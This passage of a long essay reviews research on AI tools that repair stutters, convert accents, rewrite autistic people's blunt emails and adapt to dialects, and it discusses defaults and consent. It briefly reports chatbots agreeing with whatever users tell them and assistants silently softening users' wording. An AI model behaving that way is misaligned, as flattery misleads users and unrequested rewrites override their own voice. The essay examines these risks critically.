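Twenty-three people who stutter tried the system. They first read a passage aloud, and the system reduced the word error rate from 33.5% to 22.6% for those with a severe stutter and from 14.2% to 11.0% for those with a mild one. More than a fifth of the words were still wrong for people with a severe stutter, who might want the system most. Listeners can tell from a stutter that they may have misheard something, but they have no reason to check a wrong word when a fluent voice reads it.

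The participants also talked with a researcher for seven to ten minutes. They rated the repaired audio 4.52 out of 5 for naturalness but only 3.4 for resemblance to their own voice, and seven found it lacked warmth or didn't fully sound like them. The delay averaged 3.77 seconds for a segment of 50 to 100 words. Most found this acceptable for longer speech, though two thought it could disrupt a spontaneous conversation. On the phone, nearly four seconds of silence would probably cause more confusion than many stutters do.

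*STEAMROLLER*'s developers interviewed people who stutter about their needs, but recruited them to discuss a system for repairing speech, so the interviews don't show how many would have preferred patient listeners. The paper defends removing all repetitions on the grounds that listeners usually can't tell a deliberate one from a stutter. But the speaker can, and Constantino's point about meaningful pauses applies here too. A button to preserve the last phrase as spoken would let her choose which repetitions to keep.

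*StutterZero and StutterFormer* (Xu, 2025) describes two models that convert stuttered speech directly into fluent speech. Both turn the audio into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment, and predict the spectrogram of a fluent version. They also learn to predict the words. Without this second task, StutterZero's error rate rose from 11.6% to 33.9%, so even a direct system may depend heavily on text during training.

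Xu had no recordings of the same people speaking fluently, and instead used a synthetic voice to read cleaned-up transcripts. The models therefore learned to sound like that voice, and Xu leaves preserving the speaker's identity to future work. About 20 of the 34 hours of training speech were also artificial, made from fluent recordings that other researchers had cut and duplicated to imitate a stutter.

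On 800 clips from a separate collection, StutterZero's error rate was 16.1% and StutterFormer's was 12.0%. Xu also built a pipeline that goes through text, and it beat both on the main test with an error rate of 4%. But the pipeline's speech recogniser had also produced the reference transcripts for some of the test clips, so the pipeline's lead may not be real. Every test used Whisper in place of a human listener. Whisper tends to leave out disfluencies, so audio in which a person would still hear a stutter could score well.

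Xu is a high-school student who stutters and started the project for that reason. Two speech-language pathology specialists advised on it, but the paper reports no test in which other people who stutter used the models or listened to the results. Xu suggests live calls as a future application. The models are evidence that direct conversion is possible, but not that anyone would want to talk through it.

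### A trial on Morag's claims line

Morag's company could learn more from a month's trial than from any supplier's percentages. It would ask for volunteers and randomly assign their shifts to use either noise cancellation alone or noise cancellation with accent conversion. For each shift, it would count how often callers asked for something to be repeated, hung up or became abusive, and how many policy numbers, dates and amounts callers took down wrongly. The last count matters most on a claims line, because a caller may like the voice and still come away with the wrong excess.

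The agents should also hear recordings of their converted voices so that they can judge them. Morag should listen for what the filter does to her stutter, because neither Quamer and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report testing anyone who stutters. Nguyen and colleagues' system also relies on a speech detector, which could make errors during a silent block.

If noise cancellation alone brings most of the benefit, the company can leave everyone's accent unchanged. If accent conversion clearly reduces abuse, agents who want it have a good reason to use it, and the company will also know how many of its callers are abusive to people who sound foreign.

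## Helping autistic and other neurodivergent people without rewriting them

An accent filter changes how someone sounds, but an assistant can also change how direct they are, as the chat assistant did when it replaced Morag's "Wrong file again. Third time." Directness matters to many autistic people. Autism is one form of neurodivergence, which means having a mind that works differently from most people's and also includes dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that autistic people often communicate in a frank, literal way that non-autistic people sometimes find rude and other autistic people welcome. Softening every blunt sentence treats the writer as the person who has to change.

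### The double empathy problem

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, each has failed to see how things look to the other. He called this the double empathy problem because both people experience it. Milton places the fault in the interaction, and disputes the view of psychologists who have often attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a weak "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel.

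Non-autistic people rarely experience a breakdown in understanding with an autistic person, and when they do, they can explain it by deciding that the other person is odd. For autistic people, these breakdowns are an everyday and often traumatic experience. In a keynote reported in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), Milton described an autistic ten-year-old who feels that 95% of people don't understand them. Milton also thinks many autistic people understand the majority better than the majority understands them, because they have to get by in its world.

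Several studies support the claim that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Crompton and colleagues cite research in which non-autistic people struggled to read the facial expressions of autistic people and overestimated how self-centred they were.

A stronger claim is that autistic people communicate well with one another and that problems arise when they talk with non-autistic people. This claim has less support than it used to. In an earlier experiment, 72 people passed a story along chains, each retelling it to the next person. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details fastest. Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, and the mixed chains did no worse than the others. For a factual passage, the data favoured, by 125 to 1, a model in which the type of chain made no difference. Unexpectedly,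 autistic chains lost the details of a fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones.

*The double empathy problem* (2024), a critical review, argues that researchers have defined the idea poorly and confused it with others, and advises against applying it in practice yet. That is a good reason not to build a product on the whole theory, but a developer needs only its more modest claim that a reader who finds an email hostile may have misread it.

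### What masking costs

Masking means hiding autistic or other atypical behaviour to pass as typical. Someone might rehearse small talk before a meeting, copy a colleague's gestures, or keep still when rocking would calm her.

*The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of masking, which is also called camouflaging. Greater masking went with greater depression in 20 of the 24 studies that measured depression, and with greater anxiety in 18 of the 21 that measured anxiety. Most of the links were small to moderate. Exhaustion was the most common complaint in interviews and written answers.

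*The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, a 2023 study of autistic adults, gives an idea of what a moderate link means. Masking and mental health difficulties had a correlation of 0.45. Squaring that gives 0.20, so differences in masking accounted for about a fifth of the differences in mental health scores. But people prone to negative feelings scored higher on both, with correlations of 0.44 for masking and 0.80 for mental health difficulties. Holding that tendency constant leaves a correlation of

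(0.45 − 0.44 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.44²) × (1 − 0.80²)) ≈ 0.18

This adjustment may go too far, since masking could be one cause of the negative feelings. Still, the size of the link depends on what else researchers take into account. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?*, a 2021 survey, found that adding masking to autistic traits and age only slightly improved the prediction of anxiety and depression.

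Most studies also measured everything once, so they can't show whether masking or poor mental health came first. People in the interviews described a loop in which fear of bullying made them mask and masking wore them out. One study that measured people twice found that masking didn't predict later changes in depression or anxiety, and neither of those predicted later changes in masking. Several studies found that masking and poor mental health were linked at least as strongly in non-autistic people, so masking may be hard on anyone.

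The evidence on masking includes physical measurements as well as questionnaires about feelings. *Multimodal evidence and technology-enabled accommodations for autistic adults* cites a twin study in which people who masked more had higher long-term levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, even after researchers allowed for family background. Overall, the evidence gives developers good reason to be wary of pushing people to mask, though it can't predict whether softening a particular person's emails will make her ill.

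The most widely used questionnaire on camouflaging autistic traits has separate scores for practised social skills, for watching one's own body language, and for "assimilation", which includes feeling that one is putting on an act. Assimilation usually had the strongest link with depression and anxiety. An assistant that rewrites an email saves the writer the work of monitoring her tone, but she may still feel that she is putting on an act. If that feeling causes most of the harm, the software leaves most of the harm in place. However, some assimilation questions resemble questions about social anxiety, which may explain part of the stronger link.

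### What autistic people use chatbots for

In *It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), 11 autistic people asked a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a second adviser about their own difficulties at work. They preferred the chatbot to human help. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) attributes this preference to the chatbot's convenience, neutrality and privacy. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but chatbots still have these advantages. Privacy can matter at work because a colleague who explains what the boss meant may remember that someone needed to ask.

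*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of what people do with chatbots when no researcher is present. It draws on posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr, dated January 2023 to September 2025, that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. A language model removed irrelevant posts, leaving 3,984. One researcher then labelled what users described, with 239 labels for benefits and 50 for risks. Because these figures are counts of labels rather than people, they can't show that benefits are nearly five times as common as risks.

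The largest group of benefits, with 86 labels, was translation between autistic and non-autistic styles. One user wanted to tell a colleague, "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times in the past week". ChatGPT rewrote this as a calm message that still asked the colleague to take the lead on fixing the problem. Some users pasted in other people's messages to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, and others used ChatGPT to put rambling thoughts in order or to get started on a task. One person typed that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and got help on the spot. Another found it refreshing not to have to mask, because the chatbot wouldn't take offence at a matter-of-fact reply.

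The same help can turn into what Ma and colleagues call automated masking, in which the software's voice gradually replaces the user's. One person used ChatGPT more and more because it got good results, and eventually couldn't send an email without it. They felt as though "computer algorithms" were dealing with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". They had requested every rewrite, so none was a silent correction, but each success made their own wording seem less adequate.

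Using a chatbot to interpret other people's messages has a risk too. Ma and colleagues also found users warning that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever it is told. If someone asks whether a colleague's message is manipulative, a chatbot that has only their side of the story may say yes and leave them with a new misreading.

The posts can't show how common any of this is. Ma and colleagues couldn't verify that the users were autistic or that they had written their posts without AI, and people who post about ChatGPT are probably more fluent and more comfortable with technology than autistic people in general.

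To prevent over-reliance, Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction", small, deliberate obstacles that make users think before they accept an answer. For example, a chatbot might require someone to outline a task before it starts writing. They haven't tested this, and it could stop a person from getting help if she opened the chatbot because she couldn't outline the task. One short question, such as "What do you need him to do, and by when?", would keep her in charge of the message without requiring an outline. She should also be able to skip it on a bad day.

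Ma and colleagues propose friction to protect users' planning skills and a separate measure to protect their voice. For the latter, software would explain autistic people's wording to readers instead of replacing it, for example with a note that directness signals honesty rather than aggression. It would translate in both directions between autistic and non-autistic people.

### Telling a model that the user is neurodivergent

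Some users describe themselves in a chatbot's standing instructions and hope that it will adapt. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested this on two leading models of early 2026, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They asked 24 questions about planning, technical topics, distress, and how to seem more normal. Each model answered under three conditions:

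1. It had no information about the user.
2. It had a profile giving the user's condition, traits and preferred format and tone.
3. It had the same profile and four instructions. These told it to structure its answers, break tasks into small steps, never advise masking, and briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving practical advice.

There were four profiles, covering autism, ADHD, both together, and dyslexia, which made 2 × 3 × 4 × 24 = 576 replies.

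Gupta and Buryi measured surface changes in tone and style, such as emojis and softeners like "maybe", separately from structural changes, including length, headings, the share of lines in lists, and words per step. With the profile and instructions, replies were 22% longer than with no information. They had about two more headings and 12.6 more words per step, while the share of lines in lists stayed the same. Softeners fell from about two per reply to fewer than one for every two replies, even with the profile alone.

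Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models changed the structure of their answers, not just the tone. But the instructions asked for headings, and headings, like emoji, can be cosmetic. The content of the advice is a better test, and two language models scored every reply from 0 to 4 for how far it encouraged masking.

| Model | No information | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
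| Anthropic's | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI's | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, so a developer who wants a model to stop recommending masking has to include that instruction, not just say that the user is autistic. The improvement is about a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, and Gupta and Buryi give slightly lower final scores elsewhere (0.29 and 0.40). The judges agreed well enough on only two of the six qualities they scored, which were encouraging masking and acknowledging the user's experience. No neurodivergent people rated the replies, so the scores don't show which ones users would have found helpful.

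One user, whose boss kept saying to "read the room", asked, "How do I force myself to act more normal?" Without any information, both models gave practical tips for meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the idea of acting normal, and one called the boss's vagueness "a them problem, not a you problem". Both also suggested ways to work out what the boss wanted.

Milton might well approve of the reply, and many people would find it a relief. But the user asked for something else, and may have had a meeting with that boss the next morning. A blanket ban on masking advice can overlook people who want it, just as the critique of cure can overlook people who want relief. A better reply would explain what the boss probably means, give the tips, and mention that keeping up an act can be tiring. Gupta and Buryi note that clinicians in Jang and colleagues' study worried about the opposite problem,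 that relying on a chatbot's advice would make autistic people conform more.

All these results concern a model's answers to a user. Gupta and Buryi didn't ask the models to edit anything, so a profile might not stop an assistant from softening an autistic person's emails. An auditor could test this by having the assistant proofread the same blunt drafts under all three conditions.

### Training the person on the other side

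Most communication tools for autistic people help them adapt to everyone else. Haroon and colleagues built NeuroBridge to train non-autistic people instead. The user chats with an AI character who is direct and takes words literally. The user types a message, the system offers three versions of it, and the user picks the one they think will be clearest.

If she picks "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?", the character asks whether she wants to know if it is possible or how to do it. The system then explains the ambiguity and suggests "What methods can be used?" Other exercises cover figures of speech, emojis with several meanings, and blunt remarks that the character doesn't mean unkindly. Three autistic students reviewed the system at each stage. They wanted the character to ask what an unclear message meant, as they would, instead of guessing.

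Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tried it in sessions of about 90 minutes. On a 7-point scale, their average agreement was 5.83 that it helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 5.58 that it would influence how they communicate with autistic people. All of them agreed afterwards that autism can be seen as a social difference that others need to understand. But they also tended to agree (5.33) that autistic people could benefit from social skills training, and although the exercise was meant to show a difference rather than a deficit, one participant came away thinking that the character's comprehension was "a bit below average".

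A few participants became defensive, always during the exercise on bluntness. One said that some of the feedback felt almost like an attack on how people talk. Another felt that it "takes agency away from me". These people had spent about an hour getting feedback from software that they should phrase things differently for someone else's benefit, which many autistic people have been told all their lives.

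NeuroBridge's exercise on bluntness worked least well. Five participants didn't find the character's messages as blunt as intended, and some were puzzled when NeuroBridge offered them "What's with the attitude?" as a possible reply. The study took no measurements before the training and included no conversations with real autistic people, so it shows that participants liked NeuroBridge and thought they had learned from it, but not that they now treat anyone differently. Even so, an employer that pays for software to soften autistic employees' emails could try training their colleagues as well.

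### When a device suggests the words

For some people, predicted text affects nearly everything they say. A speech-generating device speaks or displays what its user types or selects. Its users include autistic people who speak little or not at all and people with conditions that affect the muscles used in speech. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) gives their typical rate as 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 for speech. At 15 words a minute, a ten-word reply takes 40 seconds, and by then the conversation has often moved on.

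Prediction can shorten that wait considerably. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) cites research in which devices built on language models significantly reduced the physical and mental effort autistic people needed to communicate. Users are keen but cautious. *Aging Up AAC* (2024), a study of such devices for autistic adults, cites their concern about "undermining autonomy". *Why So Serious?* (2024) describes another worry that listeners will think a person who uses AI-generated replies can't communicate or can't be bothered to.

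The user can refuse these suggestions, as she can with Gmail's suggested replies, but writing her own reply takes longer. Suppose a friend asks about her weekend and the device suggests "It was good, thanks". She can send that with one tap, whereas "Bloody awful, my sister came" takes about 20 seconds to type. On a busy day she may send the suggestion even though her weekend was awful.

A model trained on the user's own words should make better predictions. Tobias Weinberg, who has typed to communicate for more than a decade, tried this on himself. He logged his side of every face-to-face conversation for seven months, collecting 19,764 messages. He and his colleagues trained a model on most of them, and he then used it daily for three months.

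The model picked up his mixture of English and Spanish and his cultural background, but it learned from messages that were more polite than he usually was. Within two weeks of starting to log, he was avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes because he didn't want the model to learn them. He went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out another 269 messages, partly because he didn't trust the model to suggest swearing only when it was appropriate. He could still type a rude remark himself, but polite ones were now quicker to say. The model also sometimes suggested intimate details in front of the wrong people.

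This is one person's account, and he designed the system himself. Weinberg and colleagues also didn't measure how much work it took to read and reject suggestions. But his experience suggests some useful features. A device could have a private mode that records nothing, and keep what it learns from close friends separate from what it learns at work. It could also offer replies that differ in attitude, so the user can complain as quickly as say thank you.

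### One blunt email, three ways

Ewan, a fictional analyst at Morag's company, is autistic. He writes to Priya, who works in another team:

> The March figures are wrong. Rows 40 to 52 are duplicated. This is the second time. I need the corrected file by 3 pm or the report will be late.

**Rewritten.** An assistant that aims only for friendliness might send this:

> Hi Priya, hope you're well! Thanks so much for the March figures. I think a few rows may be duplicated. Could you take a look when you get a chance?

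Priya now doesn't know which rows to check, that the mistake has happened before, or that she has a deadline. If the report is late, Ewan will probably get the blame. A more careful assistant would keep the facts:

> Hi Priya, rows 40 to 52 of the March figures are duplicated, which also happened last time. Could you send a corrected file by 3 pm, so that the report goes out on time? Thanks, Ewan

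If Ewan asks for a softer email, this is a good one, and it saves him from worrying about the tone. If he sends every email this way, he may end up like the person who couldn't write without ChatGPT, and Priya won't get used to how he writes.

**Annotated.** The assistant can leave the draft alone and add notes that only Ewan sees:

- "The March figures are wrong": Priya may take this as criticism of her work in general. Starting with the duplicated rows would make it clear what you mean.
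- "This is the second time": this may sound like an accusation. If you want to know why it keeps happening, you could ask.
- "By 3 pm or the report will be late": this is clear and gives a reason.

Ewan can change one line, all of them or none. He also learns how some readers react, as Delpit wanted pupils to learn the rules of standard English. But the assistant is guessing about Priya, who may be happy with blunt emails, so its notes should say only how she may react. Notes on every message would keep Ewan monitoring his tone, which is part of what people find tiring about masking. He might want them only for people he doesn't know well.

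**Left alone, with a note to the recipient.** Priya gets Ewan's original email with a line that he has written or approved:

> I write directly. If I sound annoyed and you're not sure why, please ask me.

This leaves some of the adapting to Priya. In Crompton and colleagues' experiment, telling participants whether the others in their chain were autistic improved rapport but made almost no difference to how much information they passed on. Ewan's note doesn't mention autism, so it reveals less but may also have less effect. Many autistic adults keep their diagnosis private to avoid discrimination, so an assistant should never add a label that discloses or hints at Ewan's without his agreement.

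The note also has to be true. Ma and colleagues suggest a label describing directness as a sign of honesty rather than aggression, but this would mislead Priya if Ewan were annoyed about the second mistake.

Ewan could send the note once to everyone he works with and then write as he likes. If Priya answers "I'll try to get to it!", he still won't know whether to expect the file by 3 pm. Her assistant could point that out before she sends the reply and suggest giving him a time.

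## Choosing a default and asking for consent

If Ewan tells his assistant to soften an email, annotate it or leave it alone, the assistant can follow that instruction. Many people will never give one, so whoever builds or configures the assistant has to choose a default.

### Four defaults

Suppose Morag writes "needs sorted" and has never told her email assistant what to do about dialect. The assistant could have one of four possible defaults, which differ in how much she has to do to get the wording she wants.

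| Default | To keep "needs sorted", Morag must | To get "needs to be sorted", she must |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | do nothing | find a setting or ask |
| Mark it and ask | refuse | accept |
| Convert it and show the change | undo it | do nothing |
| Convert it silently | notice, then retype it | do nothing |

Leaving a phrase like "needs sorted" alone suits a writer who meant to use it, but works less well for one who would want the standard form if she knew her reader expected it. A new employee whose manager dislikes the phrase would get no warning, and Delpit objected to holding people to rules nobody had told them about.

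Marking the phrase and asking gives her that warning and leaves the decision to her, but answering takes effort. If an assistant asks about 12 phrases in every email and each answer takes five seconds, someone who writes 30 emails a day spends half an hour answering. She will soon start pressing "accept all". Underlining the same phrase every morning also suggests to her that her English is wrong. On a phone call, there is no time to ask about each word.

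Converting the text and showing the change works well for slips like "teh", which almost everyone wants fixed. When the change is to a trait of someone's writing, a person who was happy with what she wrote has to undo the change. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with visible suggestions indicated that seeing a change may not protect her either.

The best argument for silent conversion is that it never interrupts. Its defenders could also appeal to presumed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses in the context of organ donation. Under an opt-out policy, hospitals may take a dead person's organs unless that person had registered an objection. Critics reply that failing to object is not the same as agreeing. A more careful version holds that the person would have agreed if asked, because most people do and nothing suggests that she is different.

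That reasoning justifies correcting "teh" by default, but not removing a stutter from a transcript, because people who stutter want different things in different settings. An opt-out policy also has to make opting out easy, and people can't opt out of a change they don't know about. In an emergency, doctors presume an unconscious patient's consent because they can't ask for it, but Morag's company can ask her before her shift.

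### How strongly defaults steer people

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default shifted people's decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, a medium to large effect. When people had two options, they chose the preselected one 27% more often on average.

Effects vary widely around the average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that the positive effects in this research ranged from small (0.1) to large (0.8), and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. Differences in topic and method explained only 6.7% of the variation. The time people have to decide does seem to matter. In the paper's four experiments, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer.

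This research covers decisions such as organ donation and personal finance, so we can't use it to predict how many people would change a dialect setting. But Morag checks an email in seconds, between two phone calls, and a default is likely to have the most influence under those conditions.

It also means that a supplier can't take heavy use of a feature as proof that people want it. If Sanas's accent filter is on by default, for instance, some agents may leave it on only because they never touched the setting. To measure the effect of the default, a supplier could switch the feature on for a random half of new users, leave it off for the rest, and compare how many in each group have it on after a month. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second had it on, the default would account for the difference of 50 percentage points.

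*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* raises the question of whether making a default more legitimate, such as by disclosing its purpose, also makes it less effective. That would be a problem for a government that wants people to save for retirement. An assistant has no such reason to steer Morag's grammar, so it would be good if telling her about the default reduced its influence on her.

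### Answering people in their own dialect

Some researchers have tried a fifth option, in which the assistant replies in the user's own variety of the language. This directly changes only the assistant's words, but it may also affect the user's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt their language to a chatbot about as much as they do to one another, so someone who reads replies in the standard variety all day may gradually start to use it too.

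Most people get standard replies. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how much the replies adapted to each one. On their scale, 0 means the replies ignored the variety and 1 means they differed as much as the requests did. Five widely used chatbots scored between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling, but at most 0.009 for African American Language. They scored between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin, so standard replies are not inevitable.

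People who speak a dialect don't necessarily want an assistant to use all of its features. For *DialectLLM*, linguists marked which grammatical features of their own varieties an assistant should use. Depending on the variety, they ruled out up to 90%. Other native speakers then compared replies limited to the approved features with replies that used the dialect as freely as a user might. A restrained Irish reply, for example, might call a linen closet a "hot press" but leave out "youse". The speakers preferred the restrained reply in 81% of pairs and the fuller one in 4%. For Scottish English, the figures were 74% and 4%.

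In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) tested how 498 speakers of African American Language reacted to an assistant that used their dialect. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. The assistant suggested answers in standard English for one video and in African American Language for the other, and participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the assistant that used standard English, trusted it more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall. Apart from the overall preference, the differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations.

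The comments varied much more than those averages suggest. One participant said the dialect assistant's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said it sounded "like a joke". A third disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. The same study tested Queer slang on 487 people who use it. They felt more connected to the assistant that used it, but also more frustrated, and had no overall preference. The assistants used stock phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance, which may explain some of the frustration.

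The sound of a chatbot's voice may matter separately from its grammar. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked students who use African American Language daily to rate other people's conversations with chatbots. In the written conversations, the chatbot that used standard English got the best ratings on every quality, and ratings fell as the amount of dialect rose. In the spoken ones, the students most liked an African American voice speaking standard English. Only 12 people rated the written conversations and 8 the spoken ones, and they might have judged the chatbots differently if they had talked to them themselves.

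Heavy dialect in that study relied on respelling words to show pronunciation, and respelling may be much of what people find mocking. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) had 228 Black Americans rate passages without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. On average, the raters did not find the models' dialect mocking. But one rater agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that a passage with "tuh" for "to" and "mah" for "my" was making fun of Black Americans. Raters also found more dialect features in GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews than in what the speakers had actually said, which could be a sign of exaggeration.

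Sandoval and colleagues also asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven settings. The choices included always using standard English, always using African American Language, automatic detection, and a switch that the user controls. Most people chose standard English or the switch. They favoured standard English for completing emails and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

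Automatic detection is also unreliable. Even the best models tested for *DialectLLM* identified a user's dialect only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of conversations and called it American in 31%. Newer models may do better, but a Canadian could reasonably be annoyed if a feature meant to respect her spelling gave her American spelling instead.

Training a model to mirror its users can also make it use too much dialect. When Kou and colleagues rewarded a small model only for matching the user's dialect, it put about one dialect feature in every 175 words of its replies to people who had written in standard English. It used Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, 2.6 times as densely as the users did. They then added examples that penalised excessive dialect. The model stopped imposing dialect on standard English speakers but still used some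 after a user had written "Please answer in Standard English."

So mirroring is best left off until someone asks for it, and developers should check that it turns off again. Some people enjoy it. Ten participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, liked it when a chatbot called them "mate" or "brother", or used "lol" as they did. But enjoying this in a chatbot's replies is not a reason to change what people write themselves. Someone who finds "needs sorted" odd in a chatbot's reply may still want it left in her own email.

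### What valid consent requires

Medicine has the most developed account of consent. *Informed Consent*, an entry in a bioethics encyclopedia, lists the usual elements as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Participants in medical research can also withdraw at any point. In *Yes*, Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) adapted a second account, affirmative consent, from feminist work on preventing sexual assault. Under this account, the answer is "no" until someone says yes, and consent must be voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome.

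Im and colleagues developed their model with social media in mind and say it works best for interactions between people. The software that edits Morag's words is not a person, but other people decided what it would do to her. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) later applied the model to Replika, a companion chatbot.

Informing Morag means telling her what a change does in terms she can check, which a phrase like "enhances clarity" doesn't do. Before she agrees to a voice filter, she should hear her own converted voice, as agents would in the trial on the claims line. Doctors have three standards for what to disclose: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. Most people might not ask whether a filter keeps a Dundee vowel, but Morag might, so a trial run will inform her better than a fixed list of facts.

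It is harder to make sure users understand what the software does than to disclose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people join drug trials without understanding that they may get a placebo, and that a form listing every serious risk can be too long to follow. Morag will learn more from seeing one sentence before and after the software changes it than from reading a page of terms. Designers can test whether users understand by showing them a new sentence and asking which words the software would change. If most of them guess wrong, the explanation has failed, however many people clicked "agree".

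Morag's consent is voluntary only if she can refuse without losing anything important. *Building Consentful Tech*, a guide for designers, says that people who hand over data only because they need a service haven't consented. Similarly, if the only transcript of a meeting leaves out stutters, Morag hasn't agreed to their removal by reading it. Im and colleagues, like the guide, also say that consent should be enthusiastic, which is too much to expect for a correction as small as a comma. But if an employee accepts an accent filter with obvious reluctance, her company should find out why.

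Consent is specific if it covers only what the person had in mind. Someone who agrees to have "um" removed hasn't agreed to have "maybe" removed, and someone who agrees to changes in the minutes of a meeting hasn't agreed to them in a recording that her manager will use in an appraisal. Consent is reversible only if the system keeps the original, because turning the feature off affects only future texts. Even then, people can't take back emails they have sent, which is a reason to ask them before the system first changes their words.

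The last condition is that consent should not be burdensome, which Im and colleagues define as being so much trouble that people say yes when they would rather say no. They also warn that putting complicated consent steps everywhere would place a very heavy burden on users. So refusing should take no more clicks than accepting, and questions should be rare enough for people to read them.

Whether a system should ask before changing how someone speaks or writes depends on what is at stake. In medicine, consent is required for substantial interventions but not for trivial ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the explanation that consent protects personal integrity, which can be violated to a greater or lesser degree. The philosopher Judith Thomson observed that touching someone's body against her will is worse than touching her shoes, though touching the shoes is still a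 small wrong. Changing a comma in someone's work email is more like touching her shoes, while changing her voice is much closer to touching her body. A system can therefore change the comma without asking if it lists the change where she can undo it, but it should get her consent before changing her voice.

### When the employer controls the switch

Morag's employer decides whether the voice filter is on, and her agreement means little if refusing could cost her a bonus. Im and colleagues note that people take power into account before they say yes, and that software can't fully protect anyone from a boss.

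An employer can reasonably set some rules without consent. Letters to customers go out in the company's name, so it can require a house style, just as it can require a greeting on the phone. But it should tell staff that this is a rule and show them what the software changes. Asking them to tick a consent box when they can't refuse makes the rule look like a choice. The company has a weaker claim over chat messages that employees sign with their own names, and the weakest over their voices.

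Suppliers can build in some protection by letting the employer offer or withdraw a change but allowing only the employee to turn it on. Im and colleagues argue that other people needn't know what someone has consented to, so the manager's screen shouldn't show who uses the filter. In a small office the manager will find out anyway, so a written promise not to penalise anyone matters more there than hiding the setting.

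### Preferring the standard because others punish the alternative

Suppose Morag asks for "needs to be sorted" in every email because a former manager used to mock her grammar. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has adjusted it to fit their limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Satisfying such preferences may do people less good than it seems to.

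Unlike the fox, Morag may still like "needs sorted" and say it at home, but avoid it at work because she knows it could count against her. If so, she is following a strategy that she can explain. The people Sandoval and colleagues surveyed may have been doing the same when they wanted standard English for emails but were more flexible about texts. The fable better fits one of Basoah and colleagues' participants, who said that the dialect assistant sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English".

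Finch and colleagues suggest that their raters may have preferred standard chatbots partly because technology has nearly always used standard English, and that this preference could change as people get used to technology that doesn't. They haven't tested this. *Rejected Dialects* cites interviews in which speakers of African American Language switched to standard English in advance to get better results from software, and resented the extra work. A developer who looked only at what these users typed would overestimate how much they liked standard English.

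Still, a designer would take a risk by judging someone's preference to be adaptive and overruling it. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive, because doing so assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. Critics could also call Morag's preferences adaptive, attributing her wish for standard grammar to prejudice or her contentment with Scottish grammar to low expectations.

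The assistant should therefore do what she asks, as with a filter for her stutter, but her employer shouldn't conclude that its other Scottish staff want the same. The assistant should also make it easy to change the setting for individual recipients, so she can go back to writing "needs sorted" to a new manager without having to decide how she wants to write to everyone.

### When the software changes after someone has agreed

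In January, Morag lets a transcriber remove her "um"s. In June, the supplier installs a new model that also removes "maybe" and repeated sounds. Her setting is still on, but she never agreed to the new changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people consent to an action under a certain description, and the description she accepted was removing "um"s. A clause that lets the supplier "improve the service" could describe almost any change, so she can't tell from it what she is agreeing to.

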